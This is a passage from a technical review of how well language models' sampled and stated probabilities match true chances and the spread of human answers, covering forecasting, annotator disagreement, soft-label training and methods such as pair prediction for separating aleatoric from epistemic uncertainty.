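Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, used outside randomness differently, by adapting a standard technique called rejection sampling. An ordinary program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The prompt describes the target distribution and the proposal, and the model accepts or rejects the proposed value. After a rejection, the program proposes another. For a target with a 30% chance of a 1, the model should accept every 0 and 3/7 (about 43%) of the 1s. Half the proposals are then accepted 0s and about 21% are accepted 1s, which gives the right ratio of 70 to 30.

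Accepting 43% of the 1s is itself a biased coin toss, so it is surprising that this helps. It helps because the model's error in the acceptance rate produces a smaller error in the final share of 1s. If the model accepts 53% of the 1s instead of 43%, an error of 10 points, the final share is 34.6%, an error of less than 5 points.

Across coins with every chance from 0% to 100%, the method reduced the average error of Llama 3.1 70B from about 20 points to 6. The wording of the prompt accounts for some of this reduction, because the error still fell to about 12 points in a version that always proposed a 1, where all the randomness had to come from the model. The method also reduced the bias of the three other models. But an outside program supplies the proposals, so these results don't show that models can toss coins on their own.

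Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, tried to get the randomness from the model itself. Asking for one random string isn't enough, because models also produce some characters more often than others. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters in 1,000 strings. So they asked the model for two strings and compared them position by position, writing 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order and 0 otherwise. If the strings are independent and have the same bias, either character is equally likely to come later, so the bias cancels out except where the characters match. The model then turns the bits into a number between 0 and 1 and uses that number to make a draw.

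In 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution, this method came closer to the target than both direct requests and a method based on one string. Ordinary token sampling therefore contains some usable randomness, but models lack a reliable way to turn it into answers with the proportions specified in the prompt.

### Forecasts of real events

Nobody knows the exact chance of most real events, and researchers usually ask a model to state a probability rather than simulate the event. This involves three different quantities: the event's chance, the probability the model states, and how much that stated probability changes when someone repeats the question.

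Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. If we write 100 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, the standard deviation of the outcome is 100 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 46 points. A model that answers "70%" every time gives answers with zero standard deviation and zero entropy, even though the event is far from certain. If its answers vary between 68% and 72%, that variation shows how stable its forecast is, not how uncertain the event is.

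Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured how much models' forecasts vary between runs of the same prompt. Four models gave probabilities for whether each of 675 large cancer trials would run to completion or stop early, and Fezzi ran each prompt six times for 150 of the trials. For every model, the median standard deviation between runs was about 2 points.

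The forecasts were stable but too low on average. The models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials ran to completion, an error of 4 to 10 points that repeated runs would not reveal. Some of the stability may also come from memory. Given only a description of a trial's design, the models could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials, and they often recalled the outcome. Fezzi also requested a temperature of 0 from two of the models but used the defaults for the others.

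Some changes were much larger than the median. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials. Over the six runs, 43% of its forecasts stayed the same, but on 21% of the trials it switched between 0 and 100. If three runs give 0 and three give 100, the standard deviation is 50 points, the same as for a fair coin whose sides are scored 0 and 100.

Such jumps would make poor forecasts even if their frequencies were right. Forecasts are usually measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, always stating 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 100% in a random 70% of runs and 0% in the rest has an expected score of 0.42, because the forecast and the outcome disagree 42% of the time. Averaging many runs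 would recover the 70% only if the jumps had the right frequencies, and the coin tests give little reason to expect that. DeepSeek scored 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from stating the overall completion rate for every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.101.

Reading a chance from the probabilities of the words "yes" and "no" has a similar problem. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, tried this on questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket. Llama 3.3 70B had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.265 by this method and 0.157 when it stated a probability. The model reasons before it answers, and its reasoning often reaches a definite answer, which moves the probability of "yes" close to 0 or 1.

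### A distribution over the event's chance

A forecast of 60% doesn't show how well the forecaster knows the chance. Dai and colleagues add this information with a Beta–Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast. It produces a distribution over the event's chance, not just a single number. The basic building block is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). Its variance is

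αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, but the second is much wider. Under either distribution, a yes-or-no outcome has a 60% chance of being yes and a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. This variance splits into an average variance from chance and a variance from not knowing the chance, much as the entropy did for the gambler's two coins.

| Distribution over the chance | Forecast | Standard deviation of the chance | Variance from chance | Variance from not knowing the chance |
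|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(30, 20) | 60% | 7 points | 0.235 | 0.005 |
| Beta(3, 2) | 60% | 20 points | 0.200 | 0.040 |

Each event happens only once, and the probability of that outcome depends only on the distribution's mean, so the calibrator can't learn from outcomes alone how wide the distribution should be. Dai and colleagues also trained it on human forecasts. They used the spread of individual forecasts for Metaculus and the spread of market prices over time for Polymarket, which doesn't publish individual forecasts.

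On 1,614 questions that resolved after the models' training data ended, the calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125. Two simple methods that rescale every forecast by one rule each reached 0.129, so most of the gain came from correcting overconfidence. Training on outcomes without human forecasts gave 0.128.

Dai and colleagues then compared three signals of how wrong a forecast is likely to be. The models' stated confidence in their own forecasts was noisy. The variance between repeated forecasts was more informative, but it distinguished poorly among the most uncertain questions. The variance of the calibrator's distribution tracked the Brier score most consistently.

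They call this variance epistemic uncertainty, but the test doesn't show that it measures only ignorance. Even a perfect forecaster has a worse expected Brier score on an event with a 50% chance (0.25) than on one with a 5% chance (0.05). For a given α + β, the Beta distribution's variance is also largest when the mean is 50%. The variance and the Brier score could therefore rise together because some events have chances closer to 50%. The calibrator learned how wide to make the distribution from disagreement among people and from price changes, and it has no access to the first model's internal confidence.

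### Reading a chance from repeated answers

The share of samples that give a particular answer is therefore a poor guide to the probability the model would state for that answer if asked. Someone who wants a model's estimate should ask for the probability and check such probabilities against outcomes over many events.

Variation in sampled answers can still help predict errors on factual questions, because the answers only have to vary more, on average, on questions the model gets wrong. Estimating an event's chance from the samples is harder, because the share of samples containing the event has to match that chance. With instruction-tuned models, the share is often off by 30 percentage points or more, even when the prompt states the chance.

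## Whether sampled answers match the spread of human answers

Researchers can estimate the chance that a reader will find a comment sarcastic by asking a hundred readers and counting their answers. The *human answer distribution*, the share of people who give each answer, can then be compared with the spread of a model's samples on questions of interpretation, emotion and opinion. It is a better target than counts of Wikipedia passages because it records how people answer the question rather than how often they write about each answer.

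### Why people disagree

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, objected to treating disagreement among annotators, the people who label data for researchers, as noise around one true label. Some disagreement is noise, such as when an annotator is careless, but annotators may also disagree because a text is ambiguous or because they have different values. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends better instructions or a refined labelling scheme for both ambiguity and differing values. For mistakes, it recommends retraining the annotators, giving them feedback or filtering them out.

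Ambiguity and differing values count as uncertainty about the world. Even a perfect predictor that has only the text can't tell which reading the next person will choose or what that person values, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. Carelessness also makes the next label harder to predict, but it is measurement error, and we learn nothing from it about how people understand the text.

Carelessness is hard to separate from real disagreement after the fact. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They explained each label and, months later, judged their own explanations and each other's. One pair had received one "implies", one "contradicts" and two "neither" labels. On review, only the two annotators who had chosen "neither" stood by their explanations, so the other two labels counted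 as errors. Yet the annotators who hadn't written the explanation for "contradicts" found it reasonable.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two preference datasets in which over 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. That is a much smaller role for noise than in the view Slocum and colleagues reported, that much of the disagreement among preference raters is random. Noise is hard to separate from real disagreement partly because the reasoning is circular, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out. Researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is real.

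### Measuring the match

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) take the difference between people's share of "yes" answers and the model's, and average it over all the texts in a dataset. For a yes-or-no question, this difference is the total variation distance. For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone rates a comment 4 out of 5, a model that always answers 5 is closer in Wasserstein distance than one that always answers 1, although the total variation distance is 1 for both.

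The KL divergence from people to a model is infinite if the model never gives an answer that someone gave. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average, m:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

Another type of measure tests whether a model's answers vary on the same texts as people's answers do. If a share p of people answer "yes", the variance of their answers is p(1 − p), which is largest for an even split. Ni and colleagues calculate this variance for the people and for the model on each text, then correlate the two across texts.

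The table shows why accuracy can't replace these measures. It lists how often people and three models answer "hateful" for each of four hypothetical comments.

| | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment 1 | 95% | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Comment 2 | 60% | 100% | 95% | 60% |
| Comment 3 | 55% | 100% | 95% | 45% |
| Comment 4 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 15% |
| Agrees with the majority | – | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
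| Average distance from people | – | 25 points | 30 points | 5 points |
| Correlation of variances | – | undefined | −0.99 | above 0.99 |

Models A and B both have perfect accuracy, but Model A's answers never vary, and Model B's vary most on the comments where people agree. Model C gets one majority label wrong, but it describes what people think far better than the other two.

The correlation between human and model variance can also be misleading. If 20% of people and 80% of a model's samples call a comment hateful, the variances are equal even though the majorities disagree. Most studies therefore also report a distance between the two distributions of answers.

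### Emotions and economic games

In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments. Three to five people had already labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Each model labelled every comment 40 times, ten at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. For comparison, the researchers also tested RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned on people's labels from the same collection.

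| Model | Divergence from people (JSD) | Correlation with people's entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.299 | 0.471 |

The four models' answers varied only slightly more on comments that divided people. Raising the temperature brought the distributions of their answers somewhat closer to people's. It did less to make the models vary most on the comments people disagreed about most. At a temperature of 1, the correlation between model variation and human disagreement was about 0.21 for all four. Inoshita and colleagues warn that temperature sampling differs from human disagreement, which comes from people's backgrounds and perceptions.

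Some of the divergence is unrelated to variation. On comments where every annotator chose the same emotion, the four models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. Three of the four used "disapproval" far too often. The models matched people's answers best for emotions with obvious words, such as gratitude, and worst for ones that depend on context, such as realization.

The human figures are also noisy. If a comment divides the population 60 to 40 between two emotions, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time by chance, so even a perfect model would not get a divergence of 0 or a correlation of 1. But RoBERTa's results show that the other models fell well short of what was possible.

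Answers from different developers' models may reflect ambiguity better than repeated samples from one model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people on text-labelling tasks. In the studies with more reliable annotators, the models' average agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models disagreed with people mainly on texts that people also disagreed about.

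Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested 20 models against records of people playing economic games and answering personality questionnaires. Across nine tasks, the standard deviation of the leading models' answers was 53% to 70% of people's for the general-purpose models and 93% for Centaur-70B, which was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of these models, but its average answers were the closest to people's.

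In the dictator game, a player decides how to divide money with someone else. The answers from all nine commercial models were exactly the same distance from people's choices, which suggests that they all kept proposing the same split. This may not be a failure. The prompt gave the rules and asked for a move, so a model with a settled preference for equal shares would answer the same way every time, as a person with that preference might.

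### Sampled and stated distributions

A model can also describe how a population would answer by writing a percentage for each option. *CogGym* (2026) points out that this measures something different from repeated sampling, which shows how much the model's own output varies. The table compares the two methods on two BehaviorBench tasks, using Wasserstein distance from people's answers (lower is better). The questionnaire prompts described each person's age, sex and other characteristics.

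| Model | Games, sampled | Games, stated | Questionnaire, sampled | Questionnaire, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Centaur-70B | 16.9 | 32.3 | 0.43 | 0.78 |

For the three general-purpose models, the stated distributions were much closer to the human ones than the sampled distributions were. For Centaur, the sampled distributions were closer. Across all nine tasks, it ranked second for sampled distributions and last for stated ones. This is probably because Centaur was trained to imitate individual choices, which rewards sampling answers in the right proportions but gives it no practice in writing out percentages.

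Stated distributions weren't better on every task. When the models guessed people's ages from their personality scores, Claude Opus 5 had a smaller distance with separate guesses (3.7) than with a stated distribution (5.9). Each prompt described a different person, so the guesses could vary because the people differed, without the model having to vary its answers at random.

Jang and colleagues simulated survey respondents by giving GPT-4o 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and political party, and having each one answer 100 questions from US opinion surveys. The pooled answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the distribution directly. In a smaller test that repeated each call 50 times, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

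A persona with six characteristics stands for many people who would disagree with one another, so its sampled answers should vary more than those of one real respondent, who would often repeat an answer. Shuffling the options and rewording the questions reduced the error by 21%, but the variation this added comes from the model's sensitivity to wording, not from any knowledge of how such people differ.

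Ni and colleagues also compared the two methods on judgments of hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On texts with strong disagreement, the stated distribution was closer to people's in 98% of the paired comparisons. This is partly because the sampling prompt asked for the most likely human label, and a model that always predicted the majority's choice correctly would give that same answer every time. The samples were accordingly better at predicting the majority label.

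Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, read the probabilities that three open models gave to each option in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, instead of sampling answers. When the models answered as a typical member of a country, the most probable option differed from the top answer in the distribution the model stated on 37% of the questions. Neither method was clearly better at predicting people's most common answer, but the stated distributions were closer to the spread of people's answers. People's answers had an average entropy of 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the option probabilities.

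A model can score well by giving a flat distribution, even if it knows little about the people surveyed. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo 3.1 32B for a distribution without naming a country, its answers matched Mongolia's second most closely among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia is spread almost evenly over the options, so a flat guess fits it.

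Stated distributions also depend heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to choose each of 300 US airports. Llama models of different sizes gave distributions that diverged from one another by 0.36 to 0.50, so at most one of them can be right about real travellers. Changing the traveller or other details of the prompt moved a model's distribution by only 0.13 to 0.33.

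A model's rough stated distribution usually matches the spread of people's answers better than its top answer alone. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) asked three models to state probabilities for whether news sentences were factual or opinionated and whether online comments were hateful. For every model on both datasets, the full distribution was closer to people's votes than the top label alone. For Claude Sonnet 5 on the news sentences, the divergence from those votes was 0.130 for the full distribution and 0.259 for the top label.

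### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps a model predict disagreement among annotators. It might help the model consider several readings of a text, but reasoning models are mostly trained on maths and programming problems with a single right answer. The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions, from 8 to 671 billion parameters, with ordinary assistants built from the same base models. They prompted each model to state what share of annotators would give a label.

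On texts where at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority, the reasoning models did better in only 18% of paired comparisons. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and people's answers on these texts, for prompts without worked examples.

| Task | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, written reasoning | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
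| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Writing out their reasoning helped the ordinary models on every task, so reasoning itself isn't the problem. The reasoning models always did worse than ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning, but on four of the five tasks they beat ordinary models that answered directly. With examples in the prompt, they kept that advantage only on the hate speech task. On randomly selected texts, where people mostly agreed, the results were mixed.

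Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely produced a significant gain. The researchers did this by inserting the word "Wait" when a model was about to finish, a method that improves results in maths. They also read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1 concentrated on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while the other model considered people's different backgrounds. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

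Extra computation helped when it was used to average several predictions. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B repeatedly predict the distribution of people's labels for the same text. Averaging these predictions brought them closer to the human distribution on all four datasets, for example reducing the distance from 1.00 to 0.91 on sarcasm ratings. Choosing the reply whose reasoning steps another model rated highest, a method that works well in maths, gave a distance of 1.01.

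The repeated predictions also differed more from each other on texts where they were less accurate. So the spread within a distribution the model states can be used to estimate how much people disagree, and the variation between repeated distributions gives some indication of how accurate that estimate is.

### Training on the full distribution

The usual practice is to take a majority vote among annotators and train on the winning label. Soft-label training uses everyone's labels. If 60% of annotators choose "polite" and a model gives that label a probability of q, the two losses are

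majority label: −ln q

soft label: −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

Raising q from 0.6 to 0.99 cuts the majority-label loss from 0.51 to 0.01 nats but increases the soft-label loss from 0.67 to 1.85 nats. The soft-label loss is lowest at q = 0.6. Taking a majority vote discards the information about how annotators' labels were split. Training on each annotator's label as a separate example would have the same effect as training on soft labels, because the average loss over those labels equals the soft-label loss.

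Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two methods by training small classifiers on politeness, hard-to-recognise images and ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from people's answers by 16%, 32% and 13% respectively. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and hardly changed on the others. The correlation between the classifier's entropy and people's entropy also improved on all three, most on ChaosNLI, from 0.13 to 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 is still low, so the classifiers had learned only part of the pattern of disagreement.

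Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, brought the idea to a language model with reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B writes out a probability for each label, and its reward is

reward = entropy of people's labels × (1 − distance from people's labels)

where both quantities run from 0 to 1. The distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The table shows the results on ChaosNLI.

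| Training | Distance from people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Reward for matching people, without the entropy factor | 0.192 | 74% |
| Full reward | 0.181 | 77% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate, but its sampled answers reflected human disagreement less well than before training. Rewarding the model for matching the spread of human answers improved both. The gains were much smaller on emotion in recorded speech, where the distance from the human spread was 0.580 with majority-label training and 0.544 with the full reward.

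Wu and colleagues say the entropy factor makes contested examples count for more. That explanation is doubtful because their training method, GRPO, divides the rewards for each example by their standard deviation. All replies to an example share the same entropy factor, so the division almost cancels it. The main exception is an example on which everyone agrees, where the factor is zero and the reward doesn't change the model.

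This training also changes only the percentages the model writes. A model could learn to state a 60/40 split correctly and still give the same label every time it is asked for a single answer. To widen the spread of sampled answers, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples, most of them records of people's behaviour in games and questionnaires. The models' match to the population improved by 46% to 63%, while their predictions for individual people improved by only 4% to 12%.

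### Whether an assistant should mirror people

Many uses of an assistant call for its best answer, whatever the spread of opinion. If 30% of people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, an assistant whose answers matched that spread would be wrong 30% of the time. Even when there is no single correct answer, random variation can be unfair. If 60% of annotators consider a comment hateful and a moderation system samples its verdicts in that proportion, it would delete the comment for about six in ten users who post it and leave it up for the rest, with no reason for treating them differently.

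*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) proposes deciding how to treat disagreement between annotators by how subjective the task is. It counts disagreement as noise where a true label exists and people missed it, and as worth keeping where it comes from the nature of the task. Dataset designers can also decide in advance how to treat disagreement. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) cite Röttger and colleagues' distinction between asking annotators for their own beliefs and telling them to apply one prescribed standard. When annotators disagree under a prescribed standard, they have either misapplied it or found a gap in it.

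*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* defends the opposite priority for post-training, preserving disagreement as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German). It argues that developers who treat all disagreement as error will erase the variety of human values that their preference data could have captured.

Baan and colleagues think both the spread of people's answers and the model's chance of error matter, but that one distribution can't represent both. If a model gives every label the same probability, a user can't tell whether people are evenly divided or the model lacks the knowledge to answer. They recommend using the model's distribution for people's answers and estimating the chance of error separately, for example with a second model trained to predict mistakes.

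Ni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a text on which annotators split 60 to 40. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because most annotators did choose that label, but its prediction doesn't show that 40% disagreed. A model that gives the two labels 60% and 40% matches the annotators exactly, but anyone who read the 60% as its confidence in the majority label would wrongly think it was unsure which label most annotators chose.

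An assistant can pursue both goals without varying its answers by giving the answer it considers best and adding, for example, that about 40% of people would choose another. This requires a good estimate of how human answers are distributed and a decision about which people to include. Baan and colleagues warn that one overall distribution may represent none of the groups within it. If 90% of one group and 10% of an equally large group call a joke offensive, the overall split is even, although most people within each group agree.

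## Methods for telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

Suppose a model's samples split evenly on whether a joke is offensive. The model may have learned that people are evenly divided, or it may not know which way most people lean. Tomov and colleagues proved that no calculation on the answer distribution can reliably distinguish these cases, so any reliable method needs other information. Researchers have tried using second answers to the same question, clarified versions of the question, and the model's internal activations.

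### Predicting pairs of answers

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) proposes a training method based on the idea that a student who knows an answer gains nothing by copying from a neighbour. Each training question comes with two independent answers from the same source, such as two annotators' labels for the same picture. The model predicts the first answer from the question alone, then predicts the second from the question and the first answer. The more the first answer changes the model's prediction of the second, the more uncertain the model was about how the source answers that question.

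Collecting pairs is necessary only for training. To score an answer y later, one evaluates it twice: once normally, and once as if someone had already answered y. The score is

V(y|x) = p(y|x) × [p(y|y, x) − p(y|x)]

where p(y|x) is the first probability and p(y|y, x) is the second.

The gambler's fair coin and bent coin, which lands on an unknown side 90% of the time, show what this measures.

| | Fair coin | Bent coin |
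|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted chance after seeing one head | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| V for heads | 0 | 0.16 |
| Variance that remains | 0.25 | 0.09 |

For the bent coin, V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. The coin's chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, so a prediction of 0.5 is off by 0.4 either way, and 0.4² is also 0.16. V is therefore the expected squared gap between the prediction and the true probability. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the outcome's total variance is 0.25 for both coins, and subtracting V leaves the variance due to chance.

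### Second-order calibration

A calibrated model may give the same average answer to all the questions it can't tell apart. For example, it may give a 50% chance of heads for every coin in a set of bent coins, half of which favour heads and half tails. *Second-order calibration* also requires the model to report correctly how much the true probabilities vary within each group of such questions.

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is second-order calibrated exactly when it is calibrated, in the ordinary sense, at predicting pairs. The reason is that two independent answers to one question are both y with probability p*(y)², where p* is the true distribution. A calibrated pair predictor therefore gives this outcome the average of p*(y)² over the group. Subtracting the square of the average probability leaves the variance:

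average of p*(y)² − [average of p*(y)]² = variance of p*(y)

For the bent coins, two tosses are both heads 41% of the time, and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16.

Training needs no special loss, because minimising cross-entropy on pairs rewards calibration on pairs. The theorem also assumes nothing about the true distributions, an advantage that ensembles lack. In one demonstration by Johnson and colleagues, all the members of an ensemble fitted part of a curve badly in a similar way, so their predictions agreed and the estimated uncertainty was low.

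V also gives an error margin. For any β between 0 and 1, the chance that the model's probability is off by √(V/β) or more is at most β. If V is 0.0005, for example, the true probability is within 10 percentage points of the model's at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one.

Long replies need a different score, because any particular wording has a tiny probability and so a tiny V. Johnson and colleagues use the ratio

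C(y|x) = p(y|x) / p(y|y, x)

which is 1 when the second look changes nothing. They prove that among the replies a calibrated model gives, the share that the source would never have given is at most 1 minus the average C.

Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between Canberra and Sydney. Given the answer "Sydney" from a source that it predicts will be right, it would assign Sydney a probability of 1, so C is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5, and the answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. Another model names Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%, and correctly predicts that its source does the same. Given the answer "Elsa" from that source, its prediction would not change, so C is 0.67 / 0.67 = 1. The two models' answers have similar entropies, 0.69 and 0.63 nats, but only the first model's uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

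The method can still miss confident errors. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 1, a second look can't raise it, so V is 0 and C is 1. The theorem limits how common such errors are only if the model is calibrated on pairs. The method also measures knowledge of the source rather than of the facts. If some of the people who supplied the answers believe that Sydney is the capital, a model that has learned the exact proportions of their answers gets a perfect score for "Sydney".

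### Tests of pair prediction

Johnson and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict the share of people who chose each label. In a harder version, the researchers added more classes and scrambled the centre of each picture. The table compares each method's prediction of its own squared error with the actual error, both summed over the labels.

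| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, modified network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epistemic neural network | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled on the harder version, but its predicted error stayed the same. Pair prediction detected the change with both networks. The modified network also matched the ensemble's accuracy on the original pictures, at 94.9%.

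The epistemic neural network in the last row, developed by Osband and colleagues, takes an extra random input, each value of which produces a different prediction. Like pair prediction, it can predict several outcomes jointly, which it does by keeping that value fixed across them. For the bent coin, half the values could give a 90% chance of heads and the other half 10%, so the result of one toss would help predict the next. But the network was trained on single labels, which can't show whether two answers to the same question tend to agree. The spread of its predictions therefore depends partly on a fixed component that its designers build in.

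The second test used a small language model, with 19 million parameters, trained to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with randomly chosen true statements about the digit. Early digits appeared more often in training than later ones. When asked about digit 2,506, which it hadn't learned, the model gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.0022, which rose to 0.024 on the second look. C was therefore 0.09, close to the 0.1 expected from a guess among ten digits. For "That's an even number", C was 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from a guess between odd and even. So the score adjusts for how specific a claim is, without the need to group replies by meaning.

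Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit of 1 − C. Filtering by C also kept more statements, with fewer errors, than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But C was sometimes above 1, which is impossible for a perfectly calibrated model, and for a few malformed replies it was 10,000 or more. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting replies whose C is far from 1 in either direction.

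In the third test, an 85-million-parameter model imitated experts who took shortcuts across a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model's input showed it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, a model that simply imitated the experts would cross the lake at random. Keeping only routes with C within 0.05 of 1 left those that went around the lake.

### The need for paired answers

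Most training text contains only one continuation of each passage, and some outcomes happen only once. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give the example of a patient's health in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to numerical outcomes, confirms that a model trained on single answers can estimate only the total uncertainty.

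A model can't supply the missing answers itself, because sampling it twice adds no information about the world. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest training a small model on many answers sampled from a larger one. The small model would then learn how far its predictions are from the larger model's, even where the larger model is wrong.

Johnson and colleagues expect that collecting pairs for fine-tuning will be practical for large models, but no one seems to have published a test of the method on a large pretrained language model. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a related proposal by Yadkori and colleagues, which uses iterative prompting to detect high epistemic uncertainty even when a question has several good answers.

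A modest number of pairs can still be useful for checking an existing model. For a yes-or-no question, let y₁ and y₂ be two independent answers, scored 1 or 0, and let p be the model's probability of yes. The average of

(y₁ − p) × (y₂ − p)

over many questions is the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one. With bent coins and p = 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the tosses match, which happens 82% of the time, and −0.25 when they differ. The average is 0.16. With fair coins it is 0. Johnson and colleagues use these products to correct a model's own variance estimates, which gives valid error margins even if the model is badly calibrated.

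### More than two answers

Two answers per question reveal the variance of the true probabilities but not their full distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method to k answers. In their example, a model predicts a 50% chance that a patient's X-ray shows a bone in need of a cast. The scans that get this prediction may be truly ambiguous, or they may be clear but the model can't read them. Two doctors' opinions on each scan can distinguish these cases, because doctors often disagree about ambiguous scans. More opinions reveal more of the distribution, for example when some of the scans are clear and others are ambiguous.

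A model is *higher-order calibrated* if, among all inputs that get the same prediction, the distribution it predicts over the true probabilities matches the real one. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. If variance is the measure of uncertainty, two answers per input are enough to ensure this. Matching the whole distribution takes more answers, and the error from having only k per input shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

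Ahdritz and colleagues also describe how to apply this to a trained model. They group inputs by the model's prediction, collect k answers for each input in a sample from each group, and use the results as the new prediction. For yes-or-no questions with two answers per input, their formula requires about 1,000 inputs per group to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten possible labels and ten answers per input, the same guarantee requires about 13 million inputs per group. These are worst-case figures, but they suggest that the approach suits short lists of options much better than open-ended text.

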